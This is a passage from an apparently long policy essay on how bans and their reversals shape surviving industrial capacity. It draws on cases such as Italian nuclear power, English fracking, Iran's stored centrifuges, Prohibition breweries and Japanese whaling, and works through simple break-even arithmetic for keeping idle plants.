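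The calculation assumes that the members notice the construction when it starts, and Finke adds that building times may shrink. It also favors the country that wants to leave, because the remaining members would have only four months to persuade it to stay or prepare for its departure, and that country could plan its expansion before giving notice. Finke would drop the clause if no outside country could build frontier AI, partly because he thinks the Washington Naval Treaty did fairly well without one of this kind and partly because withdrawals from the missile and non-proliferation treaties caused so much dispute.

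### Nuclear power in Italy

A national ban can change direction several times, as Italy's ban on nuclear power has over almost forty years. Italy had built four nuclear power stations by the time it held a referendum in November 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Voters formally repealed only laws that helped the state choose sites and pay local councils for accepting them. But the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power, stopped new construction and closed the last reactors by 1990.

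A law of July 2009 allowed nuclear plants to be built in Italy again. A main argument for it was the country's dependence on imported energy. The Italian utility Enel and its French counterpart EDF set up a joint company to study building at least four large reactors. The Fukushima accident in Japan followed in March 2011. In a referendum that June, less than two years after the law was passed, about 94% of those voting chose to repeal the new rules. By then nobody had started building a reactor, and the government had not chosen sites.

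Italy's current attempt to pass a nuclear energy law began with cabinet approval in October 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament* (2026). The lower house passed the bill by 155 votes to 86 on 4 June 2026, and the Senate passed it by 81 to 51 on 23 September, according to *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), an explainer by the Italian fact-checking site Pagella Politica. The Senate vote completed parliamentary approval, but the law still needed the president's signature and official publication before it could take effect.

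The law gives the government 12 months to write the rules on licensing, safety, sites and waste, but does not itself permit anyone to build a reactor. Il Giornale's *Via libera alle nuove centrali. Pichetto* (2026) reports that ministers were aiming to finish the rules sooner, by December. The government has small modular reactors in mind, which supporters hope will be quicker to build than older reactors. Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, still puts construction years away. Italy must first write the licensing rules and rebuild what Ritchie would call the institutions of nuclear power. Demand survived much better than those institutions, and Italy became one of Europe's largest consumers of nuclear electricity from its neighbours' power stations.

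### Fracking in England

Fracking releases gas from shale by pumping water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to crack the rock. The British government first paused it in 2011, after the company Cuadrilla caused small earthquakes in Lancashire, and allowed it again the following year. The government imposed a second moratorium in November 2019, when the industry regulator reported that nobody could reliably predict how likely or how strong such earthquakes would be.

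On 22 September 2022 Liz Truss's government lifted the moratorium on fracking in England. DW's *UK lifts fracking ban in England* (2022) gives the reason as energy security, since Russia was cutting gas deliveries during its war in Ukraine. The science had changed little. According to Imperial College London's *Why shale gas is not the right answer*, a British Geological Survey review published the same day found that the earthquake risk needed more research. Truss resigned within weeks. Her successor, Rishi Sunak, restored the moratorium on his second day in office, according to DrillOrDrop (2022), a news site that covers onshore drilling. His ministers published the formal statement on 27 October, 35 days after Truss's government had lifted the moratorium.

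No company fracked a shale well in those 35 days, and none could easily have done so. Projects still needed local support, licences and permits, according to City AM's *Backing fracking*. A separate rule, described by Hart Energy, stopped work whenever fracking set off an earthquake of magnitude 0.5 or more, and scientists thought the government would have to raise that limit for the industry to make progress.

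The current government wants something firmer, and introduced the Energy Independence Bill on 4 November 2026. Holder (2026), in *Energy Independence Bill*, describes one of the bill's aims as blocking fracking permanently. Hayhurst (2026), in *Government refuses to block lower-volume fracking*, quotes the energy minister Martin McCluskey as saying in September that the bill would end new onshore licences in England, while the moratorium would remain in place. A UK Government (2026) reply to a petition adds that the moratorium will still cover the licences companies already hold. If the bill goes no further, a later minister could let those companies frack without asking parliament.

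### Risky pathogen research and landmines in the United States

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other infectious agent in ways that can make it more harmful or better at spreading, usually to predict how it might evolve. After a series of accidents at government laboratories, the Obama administration stopped federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014. Privately funded research could continue. The pause halted 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. By 2019 it had approved two projects on bird flu, and researchers could resume the kind of experiments that had started the controversy.

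So work did resume during this interval of more than seven years, which ended in May 2025 when President Trump ordered funding agencies to suspend or review "dangerous" gain-of-function research, citing the danger of laboratory accidents. A fuller policy followed in July 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the policy is planned to start in mid-November and that officials will also explore controls on private research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the policy bars funding for seven kinds of experiment. The 40 projects halted in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, remain halted.

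American landmine policy has changed with nearly every president. Bill Clinton called for a worldwide ban in the 1990s but did not join the treaty, because the army wanted mines to defend South Korea. He set a goal of joining by 2006 if the army found alternatives, but George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014. Donald Trump lifted that limit in January 2020, arguing that commanders needed the weapons against strong opponents, and Joe Biden restored it in June 2022 because of the harm to civilians. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy without geographic limits.

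The United States made no new anti-personnel mines during these changes of policy. Abramson adds that it used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until late 2024, when the Biden administration made an exception for Ukraine. That exception was possible because the United States had never destroyed its stock. These presidents could change what the army was able to do without reopening a factory, so the lack of new production does not show that the policy changes deterred manufacturers.

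### Do reversals deter investors or keep them waiting?

One common argument is that a ban can keep discouraging projects after a government lifts it, because investors expect it to return. This affects long projects most. If a legal technology has a 5% chance of being banned again each year, a power station that takes seven years to build and another 15 to pay for itself has about a 32% chance (0.95²²) of getting through those 22 years without a ban. A two-year laboratory project has a 90% chance. This is consistent with the fact that bird flu experiments resumed after a ban but Italian reactors did not.

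However, the pattern would look much the same even if nobody feared a new ban. Two years is too short to license and build a reactor in a country with no nuclear regulations, and 35 days is too short for almost any project. The laboratories had seven years, and they already had trained staff and equipment. Isolating the effect of past reversals would require comparing similar projects under equally permissive laws, in places with and without a history of policy reversals.

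*Bad gas governance*, a research dataset, quotes a House of Commons Library paper as saying that contradictory policies sent "mixed messages to the investment community". The paper is about British energy policy as a whole, including the treatment of onshore wind, and the excerpt gives no figure for lost investment. In Cuadrilla's *UK Government Reimposes Moratorium on Hydraulic Fracturing in England* (2022), the company's chief executive, Francis Egan, accused the government of turning its back on an industry that could create tens of thousands of jobs. Egan had an obvious interest in saying so, and since Cuadrilla was still objecting to the moratorium, it had presumably not given up on fracking in England.

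That points to the opposite argument, that reversals preserve capacity because they give owners a reason to wait. In March 2022, with gas prices soaring, the regulator gave Cuadrilla another year before it had to plug its two Lancashire shale wells, so they were still unplugged when Truss lifted the moratorium. Some politicians also give owners a reason to wait. Reform promises to drill if it wins the next election. Its deputy leader, Richard Tice, told parliament in September 2026 that companies had already put more than £200 million into British shale, which he said proved that they believed the reserves to be very considerable. They may well have believed it, but their past spending does not show that they would invest again. In the same debate, the Liberal Democrat Richard Foord warned that such investments could end up as stranded assets.

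Companies are also still looking for gas under the current rules. The moratorium applies only to fracking that injects more than 1,000 cubic metres of fluid in a single stage or 10,000 in a whole operation, and Hayhurst lists three English sites where operators want to use less. The Environment Agency (2026) granted a permit for a test borehole near one of them, Burniston in North Yorkshire, on 20 November. The threshold explains this activity better than hope of another reversal does, because the companies don't need a reversal to go ahead.

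Keeping a site ready in case a ban is lifted makes sense only if the expected gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a gas site costs £1 million a year to keep ready. Each year there is a 5% chance that the government lifts the ban, and the site would then earn £50 million if the ban stayed off. The expected gain from waiting another year is £2.5 million, so the owner keeps the site. If there is only a 32% chance that the ban stays off long enough, the expected gain falls to £0.8 million, which is less than the cost, and it makes sense to give up the site. Frequent reversals make the ban more likely to be lifted, but they also reduce the expected earnings after it is lifted, because the ban may return.

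The two arguments therefore conflict less than they seem to. A country that keeps reversing its policy will probably keep whatever is cheap to maintain, such as a licence, a capped well or a bunker of old mines, and will struggle to attract investment in anything that takes decades to pay off. Skilled people fit neither group neatly, since an employer cannot store them and they have careers to think about. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the 2026 pathogen policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Even Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. A young virologist choosing a field has to guess how strict the policy will turn out to be and whether the next president will keep it.

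## Factories kept idle under a ban

A capped gas well costs little to leave alone, but an idle factory needs heating, maintenance and a few people who understand the machines. When a ban stops production, the owner can keep paying for this upkeep or sell the equipment for scrap. How long a restart takes depends largely on that choice.

### Scrapping, mothballing and waiting

Economists first worked out the theory for ordinary markets, where production stops because of a low price rather than a law. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied a firm whose selling price changes randomly and which cannot recover the money it spends opening a factory. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make, building the factory costs 20 per unit of yearly output, and interest is 5%. The firm covers its costs at a price of 11, which is the 10 plus a year's interest on the 20. But the price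 may fall after the firm has spent the money, so it waits for a price above 11 before it builds. Once the factory is open, the firm keeps producing for a while at prices below 10, because closing would mean paying the 20 again if the market recovered.

Between those two prices, the firm keeps doing what it was already doing. At the same price, one town can therefore have a working factory and another an empty site, purely because of their histories. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found it significant even when unrecoverable costs were small.

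In their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Robert Pindyck add mothballing to the choices, so the firm can invest, mothball, reactivate or scrap. Mothballing makes sense if upkeep and reactivation together cost much less than building again, and if profitable conditions are likely enough to return. A later paper, *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, finds that mothballing is the best choice only if prices are trending upward strongly enough and are uncertain enough. In a stable market with no recovery in sight, an owner does better to keep producing at a small loss or to quit.

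For a factory owner, a ban is like a price that drops to zero overnight and may one day jump back. This is simpler to plan for than a price that keeps fluctuating, because the owner mainly needs to estimate how likely the ban is to be lifted.

### A break-even rule

The test for a factory is the same as for a gas site: the expected gain from waiting another year has to exceed the upkeep. Call the yearly upkeep *m*, the yearly chance that the ban ends *p*, and the gain from having the plant ready on that day, rather than starting again from nothing, *G*. Any repairs needed to restart come out of *G*. If the plant is worthless as scrap, keeping it pays when

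*pG* > *m*

With upkeep of 5 million and a gain of 140 million, the break-even chance is 5/140, or about 3.6% a year.

Most plants are worth something as scrap. If the owner can sell this one for 20 million today and earn 5% interest, the sale is worth 21 million in a year's time. An owner who waits will have paid 5 million in upkeep by then, and will hold either a plant worth 140 million, if the ban has ended, or an idle one that still sells for 20 million. The two choices are equally good when

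140*p* + 20(1 − *p*) − 5 = 21

which gives a chance of 5%. In general, with a scrap value *S* and an interest rate *r*, keeping the plant pays when *p* is greater than (*m* + *rS*)/(*G* − *S*).

The same numbers also give the value of the idle plant. If the chance of the ban being lifted is the same every year and the owner never gives up on the plant, it is worth (*pG* − *m*)/(*p* + *r*). That is 20 million at a 5% chance, which equals the scrap price, and 60 million at 10%. At 3% the value is negative, because the yearly upkeep is more than the expected yearly gain from the ban being lifted.

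Owners keep idle factories intact if they expect a ban to be lifted and clear them out if they believe it is permanent, even when the text of the law is the same. These expectations can also be self-fulfilling. An owner who has spent ten years maintaining a plant has good reason to lobby for repeal, while one who sold the machines long ago may even prefer to keep the ban if it shuts out competitors.

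Owners can reasonably keep a factory idle for a very long time. If the ban has a 5% chance of being lifted each year, the average wait is 20 years and costs 100 million in upkeep. More than a third of owners would have to wait longer than that. Some would run out of money first, or their lenders would lose patience, so the rule probably overstates how much private capacity survives.

In another respect, the simple rule understates the case for waiting, because scrapping is final and an owner who expects to learn something soon has an extra reason to wait. For example, an owner might know that the ban cannot end this year, but that an election in December will set the yearly chance of repeal at either zero or 10%, with equal odds. The average is 5%, which is only just break-even under the simple rule. But if the owner waits, the plant will be worth 60 million if the chance is 10%, and can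 still be sold for 20 million if it is zero. The average is 40 million, or 35 million after upkeep, well above the 21 million from selling now. Political uncertainty can therefore keep a plant standing even when its owner thinks repeal is unlikely.

A government that wants the capacity gone can pay owners to scrap their factories. In the example, it would have to offer an owner who put the chance of repeal at 10% at least 40 million on top of the scrap price. It can also require owners to destroy or convert their plants, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires of its members. Sales of permitted products help capacity survive by covering part of the upkeep, as they did for American breweries under Prohibition.

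Governments own some of the most important idle plants and may keep them for reasons other than profit, such as deterring an enemy, having a bargaining chip or protecting jobs in a minister's constituency. *G* then stands for whatever the government hopes to gain from the plant. The chance *p* may also include the possibility that the government breaks the ban instead of waiting for it to end.

### Iran's stored centrifuges

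Centrifuges are spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs. In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The agreement was a partial ban, since it let Iran run some centrifuges but not others. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*, the agreement cut the number installed from more than 19,000 to 6,104, all of the oldest type, the IR-1. Of these, 5,060 would enrich uranium at Natanz, and the other 1,044 would stay at Fordow, an underground plant that was to become a research centre.

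Iran stored the rest of its centrifuges, which it did not have to destroy, in a hall at Natanz, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored them continuously. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* reports that Iran removed about 147 IR-1s a day in late 2015. Amano (2017) confirmed in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* that Iran had also moved the surplus machines from Fordow into storage within the one-year limit. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, Iran could use the stored machines to replace any that broke down.

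Under the agreement, Iran made some equipment permanently unusable instead of storing it. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records that Iran had removed the core vessel of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, and filled the vessel's openings with concrete. At Natanz, Iran also disabled one small group of centrifuges by removing the rotors and injecting resin into the pipes. The negotiators clearly knew how to make equipment unusable, but they accepted storage for most of the centrifuges.

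Before the deal, critics warned against leaving Iran's surplus centrifuges intact. The Tower, an advocacy outlet, quoted David Albright, president of the Washington research group Institute for Science and International Security, as saying that they "should ideally be destroyed" because Iran could reinstall them.

By the break-even rule, Iran had good reason to keep its idle centrifuges, since machines in a guarded hall cost very little to maintain. The main limits on centrifuge numbers were also due to expire after about ten years, so Iran could expect to use the machines again even if every party complied with the agreement.

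The limits failed much sooner. The United States left the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. On 8 September 2019 Iran gave notice that it would reinstall two cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, each with 164 machines of the more advanced IR-2m and IR-4 types. The IAEA (2019) found preparations for the new piping under way that same day. By November, about two months later, Iran had taken the machines out of storage, reinstalled both cascades and started collecting enriched uranium from them, according to the *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD). The analysis put Iran's total enrichment capacity at 36% above the permitted level. FDD campaigned against the deal, but its account follows the inspectors' findings.

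A larger return followed underground at Natanz:

| Date | IR-2m centrifuges in the underground plant |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | One cascade of 174 enriching |
| 30 January 2021 | A second cascade of 174 starts enriching |
| 7 March 2021 | Three cascades enriching (522 machines), a fourth installed |
| 21 April 2021 | Six cascades installed, with up to 1,044 machines |

The first three rows come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) and the last from Murphy (2021), in *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast*. Iran had owned about 1,000 IR-2ms before the deal, so it had roughly restored that number in five months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) calls this a "build-back" and contrasts it with the IR-4 and IR-6, whose numbers grew because Iran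 was making more of them. Storage explains the return of the IR-2m far better than it explains the rest of the expansion.

The stock also protected Iran against sabotage. On 11 April 2021 an explosion at Natanz disabled many of the installed machines. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, found that 29 cascades of IR-1s were enriching again by late August, up from 15 three months earlier. They estimate that Iran lost at least half of the installed machines, and infer that it had enough spare IR-1s and IR-2ms to replace them. The exact number taken from storage is unknown because Iran had stopped sharing the agency's monitoring data in February.

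The institute's survey estimated Iran's breakout time under a revived agreement, meaning how long Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. If Iran mothballed its advanced centrifuges, the institute expected a breakout time of only five to six months. Destroying them was one of the steps that might restore the 12 months that the original deal had aimed for. The institute has long favored tighter limits on Iran, and such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about uranium stocks and hidden machines. Still, it is hard to dispute that storing the centrifuges would leave Iran with a shorter breakout time than destroying them.

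Unlike the agreement, Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges, almost 22,000 of them, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). Further strikes followed between February and April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program* cites March 2026 testimony by the US director of national intelligence that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

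But "installed" leaves out any machines that were somewhere else. While the centrifuges sat in the monitored hall, other governments knew how many there were. However, The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* (2025), published days before the first attacks, reported that the IAEA did not know how many more Iran had made or where they were. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) noted that a year later the agency still could not report on their condition. Inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites by mid-November, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before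 the bombing began.

### Soviet standby plants

The Soviet Union kept its idle capacity for making biological weapons secret because the Biological Weapons Convention banned such capacity. It had helped draft the treaty, but soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian maker of medicines and vaccines that worked largely for the military. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes "mobilisation" plants that stood by or made civilian goods in peacetime and were to switch to weapons in a war.

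Outsiders learned little about this until insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. His account led British and American experts to visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and later published a memoir. He had earlier run one of the standby plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. After Kazakhstan became independent, its government let American officials see the plant, and the United States paid to dismantle it.

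The Stepnogorsk plant certainly existed, because the Americans dismantled it. Historians still argue over parts of Alibek's story, and defectors have reasons to make their stories exciting.

The break-even rule has to be adapted to fit this case. Soviet planners cared about the chance of a major war, in which they were prepared to break the convention openly, rather than the chance that the convention would end. The gain they expected was military. The chance of war would have been the same even if every other country had considered the convention permanent. A government that never meant to obey a treaty can therefore keep its factories even when the treaty looks completely secure.

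The plants never had to switch to wartime production, so their restart time is only an estimate, like that of American nuclear testing.

### Japan's idle reactors

Japan stopped nearly all its nuclear power without banning it. Japanese reactors must shut down for inspection roughly every 13 months. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, reactors that shut down for inspection stayed shut, because local governments would not agree to a restart and the national government was rewriting the safety rules. By May 2012 none were running. Two restarted that summer and ran for about a year. The lasting restarts began in August 2015, two years after the new rules took effect.

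No law made the halt permanent, so the owners had good reason to hope it would end, and most maintained their reactors and applied to restart them. Unlike most idle factories, a reactor also has a negative scrap value, because the owner has to pay to dismantle it, and putting off that bill saves interest every year. In 2023 parliament added another reason to wait by letting operators exclude some of the time a reactor spent idle from the 60-year limit on its working life.

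Even so, owners have given up at least 21 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident. Ten of these were at the two Fukushima plants. Most of the other eleven were old or small, so they would have earned too little to repay the cost of meeting the new safety rules. The break-even rule predicts this pattern. All the owners faced the same national politics, so the chance of a restart varied less between reactors than the gain from one did, and owners first gave up the reactors that offered the least gain. Local politics also varied, so this isn't a clean test of the rule.

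Progress since then has been slow. *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026), a Nippon.com survey, counts 15 reactors that have restarted since the accident. The latest is unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the Sea of Japan, which restarted in January 2026 after 13 years and 10 months offline. Its owner, TEPCO, also ran the Fukushima plant. Japan's reactors generated 101 terawatt-hours in 2025, about a third of their 2010 output, according to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026). The consultancy GlobalData expects that figure to reach only 123 terawatt-hours by 2035.

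The machinery at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa caused little of the delay. Unit 6 passed its safety review in 2017, but in 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from running the plant because of serious security failings, and lifted the order only at the end of 2023. The regional governor did not consent until November 2025. In Ritchie's terms, the materials survived, but the institutions and the public's willingness to accept the technology had to be rebuilt, and paying for upkeep could do little to rebuild them.

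The cost of TEPCO's safety work at the idle Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant passed one trillion yen, roughly $7 billion at recent exchange rates, years before the plant sold electricity again. Meanwhile, the company was also buying fuel to generate the power the plant would have supplied.

Some owners have paid to maintain idle reactors but have been unable to restart them. In 2024 the regulator rejected a restart at Tsuruga because there might be an active fault beneath the reactor, and the owner said it would apply again. In September 2026 Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, after it emerged that the company had falsified data on their resistance to earthquakes. Its president and chairman both resigned. Paraskova (2026), in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*, reports that in November TEPCO postponed its next restart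 after finding a construction problem. One more reactor, at Tomari on Hokkaido, should return in 2027.

### Germany's dismantled reactors

Germany set out to make its exit from nuclear power final. Its last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, shut down on 15 April 2023 under a law that ended their right to generate power. Since 2017, German law has also required owners to decommission and dismantle such reactors without delay. Before then, an owner could seal a reactor and leave it for decades. German owners therefore could not keep their reactors idle, as most Japanese owners did, even if they thought the policy might change.

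Each stage of dismantling makes a reactor harder to restart. The early work includes flushing the cooling circuit with chemicals to remove radioactive material, which complicates a restart but doesn't necessarily rule it out. Cutting up the large components inside the reactor building is much harder to reverse. Meanwhile the operators retire or retrain, and the suppliers of specialised parts look for other customers. At Gundremmingen in Bavaria, where the last reactor had closed at the end of 2021, the owner blew up both cooling towers in October 2025.

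Shortly before the federal election of February 2025, Radiant Energy Group, a consultancy that favours nuclear power, argued that Germany could still bring back as many as nine reactors by 2032. It thought the easiest to restart, Brokdorf near Hamburg, might need only about a year. But EnBW, which owns Neckarwestheim 2, called the dismantling of its plants practically irreversible, and PreussenElektra, which owns Isar 2 and Brokdorf, said there was no way back.

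Each side had a stake in its answer. Radiant, the consultancy, wanted restarts, while the owners had already planned and budgeted for dismantling and did not want to bet on another political reversal. Radiant also mainly asked whether engineers could restart the reactors, given political backing and a change in the law, whereas the owners asked whether they would put their own money into a reactor that the next government might close again. A reactor could well be repairable even if no one would buy it.

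The optimistic estimate is also almost two years old. Dismantling has continued since then, so the year Radiant allowed for Brokdorf is probably too short now. A German owner would need the same kind of licences and public consent that delayed Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and would also have to replace the missing equipment, so Japan's slow restart does not mean that Germany lost little by dismantling.

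## Permitted uses that keep a banned technology in production

An idle factory earns nothing, so its owner will keep it only in the hope that the ban will end. Mothballing preserves the machines, but the staff, suppliers and customers usually leave over time. Many bans, however, allow an exempt use, which is a permitted use that keeps plants or skills in work. For example, a brewery that sells alcohol-free beer still keeps its brewers in practice, buys barley from farmers and delivers to shops.

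Income from a permitted product can also cover a plant's upkeep, which can keep the plant open even when its owner is sure the ban is permanent.

### Near beer

The Volstead Act of 1919, the law that enforced Prohibition, forbade drinks with more than 0.5% alcohol. Breweries could still make "near beer", which stayed under that limit, and other products that used some of the same equipment. Hernández (2016), in *Adaptation and Survival in the Brewing Industry during Prohibition*, followed about 1,300 breweries through the period and describes how much the work overlapped:

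| Permitted product | What it shared with brewing beer |
|---|---|
| Near beer | Most of the production process |
| Malt extract | Malting the grain |
| Soft drinks | The bottling equipment |
| Ice cream | The refrigeration equipment |

Near beer preserved the most of the banned production process. According to Stack, a historian of the brewing industry, Anheuser-Busch brewed its old Budweiser in the traditional way and then removed the alcohol. To make real beer again, such a brewery mainly had to skip the last step.

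In 1923, 58% of the surviving breweries were making near beer, 35% were making soft drinks and only 5% were idle. Hernández takes the low share of idle plants as a sign that brewers thought Prohibition was permanent, while Stack thinks that firms making related products were betting on a change in the law. The figures can't show who is right, because owners could have made near beer whether or not they expected repeal. Either way, the equipment and skills stayed in use.

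Near beer sold badly. US brewers produced 66.2 million barrels of beer in 1914, but only 5.3 million barrels of near beer in 1923 and 2.8 million in 1932, according to Ohio State University's *The production of beer in the United States, 1870-1970*. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, the Kusterer family tried a near-beer version of their best-selling lager but gave up. In 1922 they sold their brewery, which had cost $400,000, for $10,000, the value of its materials after demolition. Fidelio, a New York brewery, stayed open on near beer and malt tonic but ran at less than 15% of capacity.

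Legal beer returned before Prohibition ended, under a law President Roosevelt signed on 22 March 1933. From 7 April, the law allowed beer with up to 3.2% alcohol by weight wherever state law permitted it. *The Brew Deal*, by the economist Jason Taylor, counts the breweries before and during Prohibition. *The entrepreneurial response to beer legalisation in 1933* (Taylor, Poelmans and Hayne, 2024) covers the months after beer returned, and *IPOs on Tap* (Taylor and Wright, 2025) gives a figure for about a year later.

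| Date | Breweries |
|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,414 |
| 1919, after many states had passed their own bans | 729 |
| Mid-March 1933 | 146, all making near beer |
| 7 April 1933 | About 200 selling real beer |
| End of 1933 | 607 |
| Spring 1934 | 661 |

Most of the 200 breweries that sold beer on the first day of legal sales had been making near beer, which was exempt from the ban. The near beer market had shrunk to about 4% of 1914 output, but it was enough to let them restart within 16 days of the signing of the law that legalized beer. About 50 more breweries opened each month for the rest of the year. Most of these had been idle, and The Daily Economy's *The Return of Beer* describes the "massive rehabilitations" that idle plants needed. A working brewery therefore had a head start of weeks or months over an idle one.

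Exempt use was one of several reasons for the head start. Taylor and colleagues find that larger breweries opened sooner, and larger firms usually have more money and better equipment. Some firms had also been preparing for months. Fidelio began selling shares in July 1932 to restore its plant to full capacity, four months before the election that made legal beer likely.

Breweries still had to hire workers and order supplies when beer became legal again in spring 1933. *Estimates of employment gains attributable to beer legalization in spring 1933* (Poelmans, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reports that the industry employed about 8,000 people in January 1933, over 20,500 in April and 32,000 by the summer. Atlas, a Chicago near-beer maker, hired 400 men and ordered six million bottles. A Milwaukee company converted an idle car-frame plant to make kegs, and by 30 March it was producing more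 than 4,000 a day. The near-beer breweries had not needed to keep a full workforce through Prohibition, because they kept enough experienced people to train and direct new workers.

Statistical evidence also suggests that what survived Prohibition mattered more to brewing's recovery than how much beer a state had made before it. Poelmans, Raisanen and Taylor (2019), in *The Long-Run Effect of Geographically-Staggered Legalizations*, compared the 48 states. Each additional brewery in a state in 1932 was associated with about 3.2 more breweries in 1934, after allowing for population, manufacturing and how soon the state legalised beer. Beer output in 1914 made no detectable difference. A single near-beer plant can't turn into three breweries, so the 1932 figure probably also reflects local demand, suppliers and friendly politicians.

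More than half of the industry's breweries never came back. There were 753 fewer breweries in spring 1934 than in 1910, and some of those open in 1934 were new, so more than 753 old ones had closed. Output did not pass the 1914 level until 1943, partly because of the Depression and new laws against brewery-owned saloons.

Breweries that had stayed in business during Prohibition by making near beer did well after repeal. Most beer had been sold in kegs before Prohibition, but over 80% of near beer came in bottles, so its makers gained bottling experience that suited the later market. Anheuser-Busch raised its output by 173% between 1934 and 1940, while the industry grew by 26%. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research, near beer production fell from 96 million gallons in 1931 to 3 million in 1937.

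### Medicinal whiskey

Whiskey also had a permitted use, as medicine, but for most of Prohibition no new whiskey was made for it. Doctors could prescribe a pint of spirits every ten days, and six licensed companies supplied pharmacies from barrels filled before the ban. According to Time magazine, companies withdrew only 1.7 million gallons of whiskey under government permits in 1923, compared with the 130 million gallons a year Americans had drunk before Prohibition.

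Selling old stock kept brands, warehouses and bottling lines in business, but it required no distilling. By February 1927 no distillery in the country was fit for immediate operation, according to the House Committee on Ways and Means' *The Medicinal Spirits Act of 1927* (1927). The remaining whiskey was in about 450,000 barrels, which had originally held 48 to 50 gallons each and now held about 27. At the current rates of consumption and evaporation, the committee expected it to run out in about four and a half years. New whiskey needed four years in oak, so the government had to restart distilling well before the old stock ran out.

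The government let the licensed companies distil again in 1928, according to Veach (2017) in *Doing Business During Prohibition*, but they struggled to find working plants and experienced distillers because many owners had sold their stills for scrap. The Stitzel company in Louisville hired Elmo Beam, who had grown up in the trade, and made whiskey for itself and two competitors. Cowdery (2014), in *Who Had Medicinal Whiskey Licenses*, dates the restart to 1929 and says the licence holders were limited to a combined three million gallons a year.

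Brewing survived Prohibition through near beer, but the medicinal trade did too little to sustain distilling, which was close to extinction until the government revived it. Whiskey would have been slower to return in any case, because it has to age. When Prohibition ended in December 1933, American distillers could offer mostly whiskey that was too young or too old, and many customers preferred imports from Canada and Scotland. The six licensed companies had some ageing stock and working stills, but Veach thinks these gave them only a small advantage.

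### Research whaling

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. But its 1946 founding treaty lets any member country issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and directs whalers to process the carcasses as far as practicable. Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in 1987 and stopped commercial whaling the following year. By 2019 its research fleets had killed more than 15,000 whales, and the meat went on sale.

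Japan's research permits preserved almost everything a whaling industry needs during the moratorium on commercial whaling. Crews still went to sea on a factory ship with catcher boats, and wholesalers still handled the meat. Small coastal boats also hunted Baird's beaked whales, which Japan considers outside the moratorium. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for the purposes of scientific research. Japan killed no whales there the following season, then returned with a new programme and a quota of 333 minke whales a year.

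The International Whaling Commission's moratorium had kept Japan out of commercial whaling for three decades when Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019. Commercial whalers put to sea the next morning, and boats from Kushiro brought in two minke whales that day.

Japan has killed fewer whales a year since it legalised commercial whaling than it did under the research exemption. In the last years of the research programmes, it killed about 600 a year, more than half of them in the Antarctic. It now hunts only in its own waters, where whalers caught 294 in 2023. In 2024 Japan added fin whales, the second-largest species, to the hunt and caught 30.

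Weak demand helps explain why the industry has not grown. Japan's supply of whale meat peaked at about 233,000 tonnes in 1962, when other meat was scarce, and has been around 2,000 tonnes in recent years. The main whaling company, Kyodo Senpaku, has tried selling the meat from vending machines. But in 2024 it launched a factory ship that cost roughly 7.5 billion yen, so it evidently expects to keep hunting for a long time.

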